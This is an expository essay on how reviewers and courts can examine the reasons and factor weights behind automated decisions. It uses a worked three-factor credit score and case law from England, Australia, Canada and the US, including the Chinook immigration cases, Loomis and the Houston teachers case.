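# Reviewing the Reasons and Weights in Automated Decision Records

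## What a decision record holds, and how reasons differ from weights

Organisations use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a welfare payment, a visa or a job. A *decision record* is what the organisation keeps about one such decision: the input, the result, the version of the system, the stated reasons, and anything staff did in the process. The person affected, a manager, a regulator or a court may later want to review the decision, and the record is often most of what they have to work with.

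A stated reason names a factor that counted for or against the outcome, and a *weight* is how much that factor counted. Suppose a lender refuses a loan and its record lists late payments, credit card debt that is a large share of the applicant's limits, and a short credit history. Even if all three reasons are accurate, a reader would not know whether the late payments decided the outcome or barely affected it.

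### Questions for a reason and for its weight

A reviewer can ask four things about each reason on the lender's list:

- Is it true?
- Is it relevant to whether this person will repay?
- Does it support a refusal?
- Did it operate, meaning did it take part in producing the refusal?

Bank statements will show whether the applicant paid late. General knowledge of lending helps a lot in judging whether a reason is relevant and supports the decision. A *long* credit history, for example, would be true and relevant, but a strange ground for refusing a loan. It is harder to tell whether a reason actually led to the decision, because a lender could add "short credit history" afterwards simply because refusals usually cite it. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of machine-written credit explanations, describes the supervisor's interest as whether the stated reason is the operative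 one. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what in fact produced the decision, whereas an unfaithful one may only sound plausible.

A reviewer can also ask how much weight the system gave the late payments, which is a question of fact, and whether it should have given them that much, which is a judgment about lending policy or fairness.

Official guidance covers these questions unevenly. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates a "data explanation", which lets people object that an input was wrong, irrelevant or missing, from a "rationale explanation", which lets them look for flaws in the reasoning. For the rationale, organisations may need to show which features and parameters were most significant, which gives some indication of their weight. In the United States, *Comment for 1002.9*, part of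 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on credit refusals, says reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The creditor must identify the *principal* reasons, which implies some ranking, but the applicant may never see a number.

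### Three meanings of weight

"How much did the late payments count?" has more than one correct answer, even for a very simple system. Say the lender rates every applicant from 1 (worst) to 10 (best) on payment record, card use and length of credit history, then computes

score = 35 × payment record + 30 × card use + 15 × credit history

and refuses anyone below 460. The multipliers borrow their proportions from FICO (2026), the company behind the most widely used US credit scores. In its answers to consumers it attributes about 35% of a score to payment history, 30% to amounts owed and 15% to length of credit history. (The remaining 20% goes to credit mix and new credit, which the example leaves out.) The applicant has ratings of 6, 3 and 2. Her score is 210 + 90 + 30 = 330, and the lender refuses her.

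The *coefficient* is the number by which the formula multiplies a factor. It is the same for everyone, and payment record has the largest.

The *contribution* is how far a factor moved this person's score from a chosen reference point. In a linear score, it equals the coefficient times the difference between the applicant's rating and the reference rating. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, derives the same expression for the Shapley value, a widely used method of dividing a result among the factors behind it. He calls the coefficient "importance" and the contribution "influence". His example is a student's weighted average grade. Each course is weighted by its credits, but we can say whether a course raised or lowered the student's average only after choosing a group of students to compare with.

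Suppose the average applicant is rated 6 for payment record, 7 for card use and 6 for credit history. This applicant has paid late a few times, as has the average applicant, so her payment record contributes 35 × (6 − 6) = 0, even though it has the largest coefficient in the formula. Card use contributes 30 × (3 − 7) = −120, and credit history contributes 15 × (2 − 6) = −60.

If the reference point is instead people who only just passed, with average ratings of 8, 4 and 4, payment record contributes −70 and the other two factors −30 each. Payment record has moved from no effect to the top of the list, though the formula and the applicant are the same. Lenders can use either group, since the CFPB accepts both as a basis for picking reasons. A factor can also receive credit when the model gives it no weight. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) works through a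 linear model in which one variant of the method gives substantial credit to a factor with a coefficient of zero, because that factor is correlated with one the model uses.

*Influence* is how often the outcome changes when one factor changes and the rest stay fixed. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define it as the probability that the output changes when the system is run again with one factor's value replaced by a draw from a chosen distribution. If each whole rating from 1 to 10 is equally likely, a new payment rating gets the applicant approved only if it is a 10, which brings her score to 470. A new card use rating does so at 8, 9 or 10. No new credit history rating does, because even a 10 leaves her at 450.

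| Factor | Coefficient | Contribution, against all applicants | Contribution, against those who just passed | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 35 | 0 | −70 | 0.1 |
| Card use | 30 | −120 | −30 | 0.3 |
| Credit history | 15 | −60 | −30 | 0 |

Measured against all applicants, her short credit history lowered her score by 60 points, but improving it alone would not have got her the loan. Improving her payment record alone could have, even though that record had not lowered her score. Influence also depends on where the lender sets the pass mark. With a pass mark of 440, the influence of credit history rises from 0 to 0.1, although the coefficients and the contributions measured against all applicants stay the same. Influence also depends on the replacement values used in the test, which is why Zhang and colleagues describe the measure as relative to the testing protocol.

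35, nothing, 70 points and one in ten are all true answers to the reviewer's question about late payments. A record that held only "payment history: 35%" would give roughly the coefficient, but not the other three answers. FICO warns alongside its percentages that the importance of any factor depends on the information in the entire credit report.

### Two senses of unreviewable

People call weighting "unreviewable" both when the reviewer lacks authority over it and when the reviewer lacks evidence of it. If the applicant complains that the lender counted her late payments too heavily, she might be told that weighing the factors is the lender's job and the reviewer has no power to redo it, or that nobody can establish how heavily the late payments counted.

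English judicial review is the standard example of limited authority. According to *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021), courts examine whether the process that produced a decision was correct. They generally don't examine whether the outcome was right, with a few exceptions such as discrimination. Similarly, they leave the decision-maker to decide how much weight to give each reason.

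The problems of authority and evidence can occur separately. A court might have the lender's whole formula and still decline to substitute a coefficient of 20 for one of 35. A senior manager at the lender may have the power to reverse any refusal but no way to find out what weight the system gave to any factor. A new right of appeal would help only with authority, and better record-keeping would help only with evidence.

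A reviewer who can make the decision afresh can often do without the original weights, because she can apply her own. Even if she has no power to replace the weights, she might need to know them to check that the record is accurate. If the record describes late payments as a minor factor when they decided the case, it is inaccurate, even though the lender is free to choose how much weight to give them.

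*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), an independent researcher's paper on what the record of a contested decision should contain, makes a similar distinction. Brandes separates four properties. A record *conforms* if it passes mechanical checks of its format, and it is *adequate* if a reader can use it to explain the decision, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. *Fidelity* is whether the record is true of the decision, and the *merits* are whether the decision was right. The evidence problem concerns fidelity. Any procedure that uses only the record will give the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form, so checking fidelity requires outside evidence, such as the cited documents or a second record written by a party the decider doesn't control. The merits are closely related to the authority question, though Brandes argues only that a good record of a wrong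 decision lets a reviewer find the error.

Brandes proposes ten questions that a decision record should answer, including what material was considered, who decided, and where someone can challenge the decision. None is directly about how much each consideration counted. The closest are "under which rule, applied how" and whether anyone can re-derive the decision. Full answers to those two would reveal the weights in a scoring formula, but nobody may be able to re-derive a judgment call.

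Records in use may not even explain why a rule applied, let alone how much weight each reason carried. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act after restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, with Brandes checking its grades.

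### The reviewability framework

Cobbe and colleagues offer the fullest list of what an organisation should keep. Their framework, *reviewability*, draws on English administrative law, which governs public bodies and treats a decision as a process that begins long before the outcome and continues after it. The framework divides an automated decision process into four stages and twelve steps, with records to consider at each.

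| Stage | Steps | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Contracts and specifications; the system's aim, scope and justification; what it replaces; risks found and measures taken |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Origin of the data; choice of factors and proxies; treatment of missing values; methods tried and dropped; coefficients and other settings; test results and the definition of fairness behind them |
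| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff procedures and training; inputs, outputs, times and system versions; what staff saw and did; how the organisation communicated and acted on the decision |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Why and how an audit took place, its findings and what followed; what the organisation released, to whom, when and on what basis |

Cobbe and colleagues don't want organisations to keep everything. Records should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the people likely to need an account. Huge, unsorted logs can hide a problem, and they also create privacy risks. When a system is in use, Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what happens as well as what is supposed to happen, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedures. If the lender's manual requires a loan officer to examine every borderline score, but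 the officers click through without looking, the manual is not evidence that a person reviewed those scores.

Cobbe and colleagues accept that explanations of models help with some jobs, such as model engineering, but they object that the model is only one component and that problems often start elsewhere, in the system's purpose, the assumptions behind its design or the people around it. An explanation of the loan model could correctly present late payments as a factor without revealing that a data supplier had attached another customer's history to the file. Explanations also tend to leave the affected person to understand and argue with a model that she probably had little choice about dealing with. Attention to models also contributes to what Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity", where the people in charge never think to record the organisational side.

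This approach is quite useful for reviewing reasons. Administrative law requires decision-makers to consider all relevant information and no irrelevant information. A reviewer can check much of that by looking at the factors the designers selected, the training data and the inputs in the case, without understanding how the model works. Weight is harder to review, because a list of inputs shows that late payments were available to the model but not how much they counted. Under the framework, the record of the training step should include "coefficients (variable weights)" and other settings, partly so that somebody could reconstruct the model to some degree. The coefficients are all a reviewer needs to assess weight in the three-factor score, but many systems have no such number for each factor.

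Keeping records also does not guarantee that they are accurate. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or even falsifying records kept for accountability. Cobbe and colleagues list the integrity of records as an open problem and concede that even useful transparency may not give a definitive understanding of how a process works.

### What scorecards, trained models and language models can leave in a record

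A points scorecard like the one above is easy to check because the record can hold the entire formula, the applicant's ratings and the pass mark. Anyone with a calculator can then reproduce the refusal and every column of the first table. *Brain API* (2026), which describes control software for AI agents, compares a record detailed enough to re-derive a decision with an ordinary log of requests admitted or rejected. Its designers posed six questions that an auditor might ask after the fact. The full record contained answers to all six, and the log contained answers to two. An auditor can use the recorded ranking of options to work out which should have won, and compare that with what the system did. This is the designers' own test, though, and it confirms only that the choice followed from the recorded ranking, so it would miss an error in the ranking itself. Reviewers may also be unable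 to get evidence that exists. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and its intellectual property was protected.

A trained statistical model usually has no coefficients to record. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) trained one common type, LightGBM, on about 396,000 records of loans from the US platform LendingClub, using 21 factors. LightGBM adds up the outputs of many small decision trees (here up to 10,000), each of which sorts applicants through a series of splits. A factor may matter a great deal on one branch and not at all on the next. The lender can record the inputs, the exact model version and the output, but the weights have to be calculated separately afterwards, as a *post-hoc* explanation.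 A contribution calculated this way depends on its reference point, as it did in the linear score.

A stated reason can leave out the direction of an effect as well as its size. In AlMarri and colleagues' LightGBM model, a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment, but in three language models working from the same kind of loan data, it lowered the prediction. A refusal notice that says only "interest rate", in the short form the CFPB permits, would fit either system, but it would mean that a low rate counted against the applicant in the LightGBM model and that a high rate did in the language models.

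A language model can write reasons for its own decision, and it will add percentages if the prompt requests them. Such a percentage is a *reported weight*, which is text the model generates and not a measurement of the process that produced the decision. Engineers also call a language model's billions of internal parameters its "weights", but no single parameter is the weight given to a factor such as late payments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) places the reasons for a frontier model's decision, "if anywhere", in activation patterns, the internal numerical states that arise as the model runs, which people cannot currently interpret. The article concludes that AI-assisted administration needs a new kind of record.

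AlMarri and colleagues compared language models' descriptions of how factors affected their predictions with the calculated contributions of those factors. They had three models estimate the chance of repayment, and separately asked each model whether a given factor would count for or against an applicant. All three answered that a high ratio of debt to income counts against the applicant. The calculated contributions mostly agreed, but for one model, Gemma-2-9B, high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. Anyone who relied on that model's answer would have been wrong about the direction of the effect for some applicants, quite apart from its size. I would not rely heavily on this result, if only because the models were small ones from 2024. The researchers also asked about each factor in general rather than about a particular refusal, and they approximated the contributions from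 a few random orderings of the factors per loan, so part of the mismatch could come from how the study measured it.

Credit researchers have also proposed a mixed arrangement, in which a statistical model decides, a calculation produces the contributions, and a language model turns them into a letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes an example letter that gives the applicant's estimated risk as 70% against a limit of 25%, lists the length of the requested loan as the main reason, and adds that the credit history helped slightly. The study rates the letter fully faithful because its values, directions and ranking match the calculated contributions. However, any flaw in the numbers the language model received passes into the letter. Results are worse when the language model doesn't receive these numbers. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools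 in Credit Risk* (2026) found generally low agreement with the credit model's own ranking of factors when the language model had to infer that ranking. The prose reads just as smoothly in both cases, so a lender that keeps the letter but discards the calculation can no longer tell which kind of letter it has.

The letter also recommends a much shorter loan, ideally close to 18 months, as the most effective way to improve the applicant's chances. This advice is about influence, but the calculation behind the letter measured contribution. In the three-factor score, the short credit history took 60 points off the applicant's total, yet no change to it would have reversed the refusal. To find out whether a shorter loan would have reversed the refusal in this letter, someone would have to rerun the same model with only the loan term changed.

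## How courts review reasons and leave weight to the decision-maker

A court that finds a public body's decision unlawful on *judicial review* normally sends the case back instead of making the decision itself. The judge checks whether the body followed a proper procedure, whether it stayed within its powers, and whether a reasonable decision-maker could have reached the result. In these checks, courts treat the choice of factors very differently from the weight given to each one.

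### Relevance belongs to the court and weight to the decision-maker

The High Court of Australia gave a much-cited statement of the rule in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986). A minister had to decide whether to grant land in the Northern Territory to an Aboriginal land trust. Peko-Wallsend, a mining company with a uranium deposit there, had written to the government that an earlier report understated how much the grant would harm the company, but officials left this out of their summary for the minister. The court held that a decision-maker errs by ignoring a factor only if the law requires him to consider it. If the statute doesn't list the required factors, judges infer them from its subject matter, scope and purpose. The minister could rely on a summary, but he lost because this one omitted something he had to consider. Justice Mason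 wrote that if the statute doesn't indicate how much weight each factor should get, the decision-maker generally decides.

The leading British case is *Tesco Stores Limited v. Secretary of State for the Environment and Others* (Keith, Ackner and colleagues, 1995). Three companies were competing to build a food superstore in Witney, near Oxford, and Tesco offered to pay for a new road. The Secretary of State gave the offer little or no weight and chose a rival. Tesco argued that he had failed to consider a relevant factor, but five law lords rejected its appeal. According to Estates Gazette's summary of the ruling, courts decide which factors are relevant, and a decision is invalid if the decision-maker wrongly treats a relevant factor as irrelevant. Weight is entirely for the decision-maker, who may give a relevant factor no weight if he has rational planning grounds for doing so.

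A decision-maker may not, however, give any weight to an irrelevant factor. In *Sainsbury's Supermarkets Ltd, Regina (on The Application of) v Wolverhampton City Council* (2010), a council wanted to take land from Sainsbury's by compulsory purchase so that Tesco could build on it, and Tesco promised to help restore a listed building elsewhere. By four to three, the UK Supreme Court held that the council could not give this unrelated promise any weight when deciding whether to take the land.

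A decision-maker must give an irrelevant factor no weight, but may give a relevant one any weight, including none. A court that leaves weighting to the decision-maker may therefore still need to know whether a particular weight was zero. The judge could look up the coefficient in a points formula, but a trained model's list of inputs would not show whether a listed factor had any weight.

English judges also have to consider whether an error influenced the outcome. Since 2015, a statute has required them to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the error, except in cases of exceptional public interest. In the loan example, a judge applying that test would want to know whether the loan would still have been refused without the late payments, which the coefficient alone cannot establish.

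Canada has a similar rule about evidence. In *Canada v Vavilov* (2019), the country's leading case on judicial review, the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the decision-maker's reasoning is coherent and fits the facts and the law. Judges should not reweigh or reassess the evidence unless the circumstances are exceptional.

### When a court will examine weight

Legislators can roughly fix a factor's weight themselves. English planning law requires decision-makers to have "special regard" to preserving listed buildings and their settings. In 2014 the Court of Appeal considered permission for four wind turbines near Lyveden New Bield, an Elizabethan building in Northamptonshire. It held that the "special regard" duty required the planning inspector to give harm to the building's setting "considerable importance and weight" rather than treat it as an ordinary factor.

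Such duties often leave decision-makers a lot of discretion. English councils must give "reasonable preference" to certain groups, such as people in overcrowded homes, when they allocate social housing. Newham, a London borough, ranked most applicants in these groups by how long they had waited and did not add up their separate needs. A family with several needs challenged the scheme, but in 2009 the House of Lords declined to make Newham adopt a more detailed one.

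Courts can also step in when a weighting is irrational. The Estates Gazette report of the Tesco case puts the limit at unreasonableness "in the Wednesbury sense". The term comes from a 1948 case and means a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Justice Mason accepted in 1986 that a court might set aside a decision if the decision-maker gave far too little weight to a factor of great importance, or far too much to a trivial one. He preferred to call this manifest unreasonableness, and warned judges not to slide into reviewing the merits.

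Mistakes about the evidence are easier to challenge than the weight given to it. Under *Vavilov*, a judge can intervene if the decision-maker fundamentally misunderstood the evidence or failed to account for it. If an official refuses a visa because he thinks the applicant is unemployed, and her file contains a current employment contract, the judge can correct him without deciding how much unemployment should matter.

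The largest exception is *proportionality*, which English courts apply mainly when a decision restricts a human right. The judge must assess whether the public body fairly balanced the right against its aim. In a 2001 case about prison staff searching prisoners' legal letters while the prisoners were absent, Lord Steyn said that proportionality may require judges to consider the relative weight the decision-maker gave to different interests.

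A judge applying any of these exceptions needs evidence of how the decision-maker weighed the factors. For human officials, that evidence is mostly what they wrote. An inspector who dismisses harm to a listed building in half a sentence has probably not given it considerable weight. The same inference would be unsafe for text from a language model, because a model can write at length about a factor that hardly affected its output.

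### Reasons supplied after the decision

Because judges rely so heavily on written reasons, they want the reasons that existed when the decision was made, not better ones that a lawyer thought of later. The American rule comes from *SEC v Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers convert preferred shares they had bought during its reorganisation into shares in the new company. It relied on what it took to be settled judge-made rules about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rules did not support the refusal. The Commission also defended its order in court by pointing to its own experience with reorganisations. The justices declined to uphold the order on that basis because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it decided. The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result based on its experience,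 and won in 1947.

The fullest recent UK discussion is *AI and Public Law* (Lord Sales, 2025), a lecture that the Supreme Court justice gave to government lawyers. He explains that even officials acting in good faith may rationalise a decision to meet the challenger's question. A body that had to give reasons at the time therefore can't ordinarily expand or change them later, particularly without a record from the time to support the new version. If the body gave no reasons at first, courts have sometimes accepted an explanation in later correspondence. Lord Sales thinks judges should in principle be more open to this with automated systems, since having to give reasons immediately may make them slower and less efficient. But he wants judges to examine later reasons carefully, especially if the responsible official can't personally explain why the system reached its result.

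Canadian courts still apply the bar. In *Bista* (2026 FC 128), the Federal Court sent a visa case back for a new decision. The judge would not accept counsel's reasons in place of the visa officer's, and held that the court could not supplement the officer's reasons with its own (Canadian Lawyer, *Federal Court remits case, as reasons of immigration minister's counsel can't replace visa officer's*).

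The bar allows some later work on an automated decision. If an agency reruns the stored model on the stored file and gets the original score, it has produced evidence about the original decision. But if it asks a language model to write a fuller justification, it is doing roughly what the Commission did in *Chenery*. Calculated contributions are harder to classify. They come from the model that made the decision, but an analyst who calculates them a year later chooses the reference point after the challenge has begun. For the loan applicant, changing the reference point moved her payment record from no effect to the top of the list. An agency would have a stronger case if it recorded its method and reference point at the time of the decision.

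### Opacity, disclosure and expert evidence

Sales distinguishes three sources of opacity: owners protecting their intellectual property, people's inability to read code, and the complexity of the system itself. He cites the American legal scholar Cary Coglianese's point that learning algorithms, unlike traditional statistical formulas, don't attach a coefficient to each factor. His British examples include a Home Office tool that assigned risk ratings to visa applications and an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to choose benefit claims for investigation.

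Ordinary judicial review procedure in England is badly suited to automated decision systems. Judges work mostly from written statements, rarely hear experts or cross-examination, and usually don't order disclosure of documents. They rely instead on the *duty of candour*, which requires a public body to volunteer the relevant facts and its reasoning, even if this damages its case. But an official can be candid about a model and still not know how it weighted the factors.

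Lord Sales proposes several adjustments. Claimants may need the code, and if it is commercially sensitive, courts could limit access to a named group of people, as they do in intellectual property cases. He thinks judges should be more willing to hear experts, and perhaps to let the other side cross-examine them. More of the evidence would come from design documents and training manuals. He would apply the duty of candour before a claim begins, because claimants need information early to show an arguable case, and he would like judges to be more willing to extend the three-month time limit. Where there are signs of a systemic problem, the court might shift the burden to the public body to explain how its system works, since the public body holds the information. He is more cautious about asking judges whether a whole system carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness, because that could require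 statistical work that courts are not well equipped to do.

These are suggestions by one judge in a lecture, and they bind nobody. They would also help more with some questions than with others. To check that an official considered the right factors, Lord Sales recommends looking at four matters:

- whether each input has an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision
- how accurately the system performs in live use
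- how important the factors outside the algorithm are to the overall decision
- how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction.

A claimant could establish all four of these and still not know how much weight the algorithm gave to each input, such as her late payments or her job history.

### The Chinook cases

Canada's Federal Court has repeatedly dealt with missing records of this kind in challenges to immigration decisions that officers made with software called Chinook. Chinook is an Excel-based tool developed in 2018 to handle a growing number of temporary residence applications. According to *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026), the immigration department says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence for decision-making and doesn't recommend decisions. If so, it has no weights of its own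 to review, but judges still had to decide how much an applicant may learn about a tool's part in a decision.

In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur wanted a work permit to start a business installing elevators and escalators. The officer considered his revenue projections speculative and refused the permit. The applicant argued that artificial intelligence had produced the decision and that nobody had explained how the software affected outcomes. Justice Brown (2023) found that a visa officer had made the decision, though he accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled material for it. The department would dispute that description of the software's role. He held that the court must decide whether the decision was reasonable and the process fair, whether or not artificial intelligence was used. The applicant also pointed to his past trips abroad and to his wife and children,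 who would stay in Iran, but the judge said he would not reweigh the evidence.

*Mehrara* (2024 FC 1554) has the most detailed treatment. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian trained in chemical engineering, had run a production business until the pandemic halted it. She applied for a permit to study for a master's degree in management in Canada and planned to bring her son, while her husband stayed in Iran. The officer doubted that Mehrara would go home and refused the permit for that reason. The notes listed weakened family ties and an illogical study plan as reasons, and recorded that the officer had used Chinook.

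Justice Battista (2024) described one software module that arranged details such as age and marital status in columns, and another that offered ready-made reasons for refusal that officers could adapt. The applicants argued that the software had constrained the officer's judgment, and that the court couldn't properly review the decision without three kinds of record, which the department deleted every day.

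- *Working notes* are an officer's reminders to herself while she handles a file. The judge held that her final notes superseded them, and that an officer's thoughts were at most marginally relevant to an assessment of her reasons.
- *Risk indicators* are warnings based on trends in earlier applications. The applicants' file had "N/A" in that field, and the officer testified that she didn't know what the indicators were. The judge concluded that they had played no part.
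- The *spreadsheet* brought the notes, the indicators and the application details together. Apart from the working notes, all of its contents were also in the department's main case system, so the judge did not require it.

He added that the applicants' main complaint was a mismatch between their evidence and the officer's reasons, and that he could decide this from those two alone. He then set the refusals aside. The officer had not explained why travelling with one close relative, while leaving another behind, would make Mehrara less likely to return. She also had not dealt with the detailed study plan, which explained why a former business owner wanted management training and how she would use it.

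The point about relatives comes close to a dispute over weight. The officer treated the son in Canada as more important than the husband in Iran, and a judge who simply disagreed with that would have been reweighing the evidence. Justice Battista objected instead that the officer had not explained it. On that approach, a new refusal that gave each relative the same weight might well survive review if the officer included a plausible explanation.

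*Mehrara* also shows which questions about a reason this type of review covers. The judge tested whether the stated reasons were true, relevant and supported, but not whether they had actually influenced the decision. He treated the working notes, which might have helped to show that, as barely relevant. The refusals in *Haghshenas* and *Mehrara* share a sentence, word for word, that begins "Weighing the factors in this application". It records that the officers weighed something, but not how much each factor counted. Neither judge traced the sentence to the software's ready-made reasons.

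Courts have repeatedly rejected general objections to Chinook. In *Raja*, Justice Ahmed (2023) found no evidence that the software had caused an officer to miss a key consideration. A commentary on Mondaq describes two later rulings. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), an applicant whose relatives had received similar refusals inferred that software had decided them all, but the court attributed the similarity to their shared documents. In *Pjetracaj* (2025 FC 103), the court found no evidence that the officer had used Chinook and added that its use raises no issue of reasonableness or fairness without "clear evidence". The commentary suggests that this may be a new standard of proof, which could force applicants to hire technical experts.

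Challenges to the reasons themselves have done better. Karas and Asadi describe two cases from 2023. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were largely boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook, and the judge set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly considered a detailed study plan, although the judge did not find that Chinook had necessarily caused this. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) observes that applicants must show how the technology affected their case, but often cannot get the information they need to do so.

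Justice Battista saw part of this problem, warning that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the missing material could matter in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that an applicant is entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology. It links the ruling to *deliberative secrecy*, the general rule that shields a decision-maker's internal deliberations unless there is some reason to suspect unlawfulness. It recommends that critics try access-to-information requests and law reform instead.

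### Undisclosed scores in Wisconsin and Houston

In two American cases, software weighed factors using methods that the vendors kept secret. The courts applied the constitutional right to due process, which guarantees fair procedure when the government takes away someone's liberty or property.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the scores when he refused probation and sent Loomis to prison. COMPAS's developer would not disclose how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores, and Loomis argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

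In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The scores came from his criminal history and his own answers, which he could check, and he could see the scores and argue against them. The court did impose conditions on future use. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must also carry warnings, including one that the company does not disclose the weights. The court did not order the company to reveal them. (The EU's Court of Justice took up a secrecy claim over a credit score in 2025, under data protection law.)

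*Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston ISD* (2017) concerned a school district that scored teachers by how much their students' test results had improved compared with expectations. The district used the scores in decisions to end teachers' contracts. A software company calculated the scores and kept its methods secret. The teachers' expert testified that without the equations, source code and assumptions, the scores remained a black box. The district conceded that mistakes could happen, but it would not promptly correct one teacher's score because a new analysis might change every other teacher's score.

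The federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He did not order disclosure, reasoning that if a public body's secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. He rejected a separate claim that the scoring was irrational, because the constitutional standard of rationality allows governments to use blunt tools. The parties later settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

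Part of the difference between the rulings is procedural. The Houston judge was deciding only whether the claim could go to trial, so he had to read disputed evidence in the teachers' favour, whereas Loomis was appealing against a sentence already imposed. The courts also understood accuracy differently. The Wisconsin court was satisfied that Loomis could check what went into the score, while the Houston judge wanted teachers to be able to check the calculation too. In the loan example, an applicant in Loomis's position could confirm her ratings of 6, 3 and 2 and see the total of 330, but she could not discover that someone had typed 35 where the lender meant 25.

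The role of the score also mattered. A Houston teacher could lose her job because of it. In Wisconsin, a judge decided the sentence, gave other reasons for it, and later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The state Supreme Court relied on that statement, although it came from the person whose decision was being challenged and nobody could rerun the sentencing to test it. The score may well have made no difference. But if courts demand less transparency when a score had little weight, they need a better way to determine that weight than asking the person who used the score.

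### Who weighed the factors in a trained model?

Suppose an immigration department lets a trained model decide visa applications, and an applicant complains that the model gave too much weight to her self-employment. The department could answer that it is for the decision-maker to decide how much weight each factor gets. Whether that answer is sound depends on why courts defer to decision-makers on weight.

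*Vavilov* gives several reasons for deferring to findings of fact, including judicial efficiency, certainty and public confidence, and the better position of the first decision-maker. Justice Brown added visa officers' experience and knowledge of local conditions. Deference also has a constitutional basis, since legislators gave the discretion to a particular official and not to a judge. Efficiency supports deference to a model just as well. Experience supports it in part, since a model may draw on far more cases than any officer has seen, although it may not recognise an unusual one. The constitutional reason is harder to apply to a model, because no statute gave discretion to the model or its vendor. Sales warns that legal authority to delegate a decision to another person does not necessarily cover an automated system.

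A court might still defer if the department itself had exercised judgment over the weights, but training makes this hard to show. In the simplest case, a linear model, training software looks for the coefficients *w* that make

Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)²

as small as possible over a set of past cases, where xᵢ holds the factors in case *i* and yᵢ is its outcome. People choose the factors, the past cases and the outcome to predict, and arithmetic does the rest. If the department switched the outcome from "overstayed a visa" to "an officer refused the application", the weight of self-employment would probably change, although nobody had changed their mind about self-employment.

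The department could look at the fitted coefficients and approve or alter them. It would then have chosen its weights in much the same sense as Newham did, and it could claim the same deference. A model made of thousands of decision trees has no such list of coefficients to approve, so the department can judge only how the system was built and how well it performs.

Coglianese thinks this can be enough. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), he argues that automated government could satisfy the existing principles of American administrative law, and might even improve on human officials in expertise and democratic accountability. Officials would have to state an algorithm's goal precisely, and private motives would not affect how the algorithm pursued it. He concedes that such a government might show people less empathy. A defender could add that courts never required human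 officers to know how much weight they gave each factor. The officers in the Chinook cases wrote only that they had weighed the factors, and judges accepted that.

In a 2019 article on judicial review of automated decisions, Jennifer Cobbe, who later co-wrote the reviewability framework, applied the existing grounds of English law to machine learning. These include the rules against handing a decision to someone else and against applying a policy too rigidly. Sales cites her when he suggests that courts may find automated systems inappropriate where officials need to exercise discretion case by case or make exceptions to a policy. On this view, a judge can ask whether anybody exercised the discretion at all before asking how they weighed the factors. Courts have always been able to ask that first question. A minister who simply adopts someone else's advice without exercising their own judgment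 acts unlawfully, even if the advice is good.

Cobbe's approach looks stronger for decisions that the law leaves to an official's judgment. Good average performance is a reason to trust a system, but it doesn't show that anyone considered whether self-employment should count against this applicant. It also helps little if the model learned to predict something other than what the legal test requires, such as past refusals instead of future overstaying. Human officers may be just as unable to state their weights, but an officer can read a study plan that doesn't fit the usual pattern and change her mind. Sales would accept an automated system if a person exercises meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered all the relevant data. In that case, the court has a human decision to defer to.

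Coglianese's approach is more convincing for the design of a system, where officials make choices that courts normally respect. The Houston judge reasoned similarly when he rejected the claim of irrationality, even though the method was secret. Without replacing any weights, a court could defer to the department's choice of factors and its tolerance for error, and still require the department to prove that the model predicts the right thing accurately.

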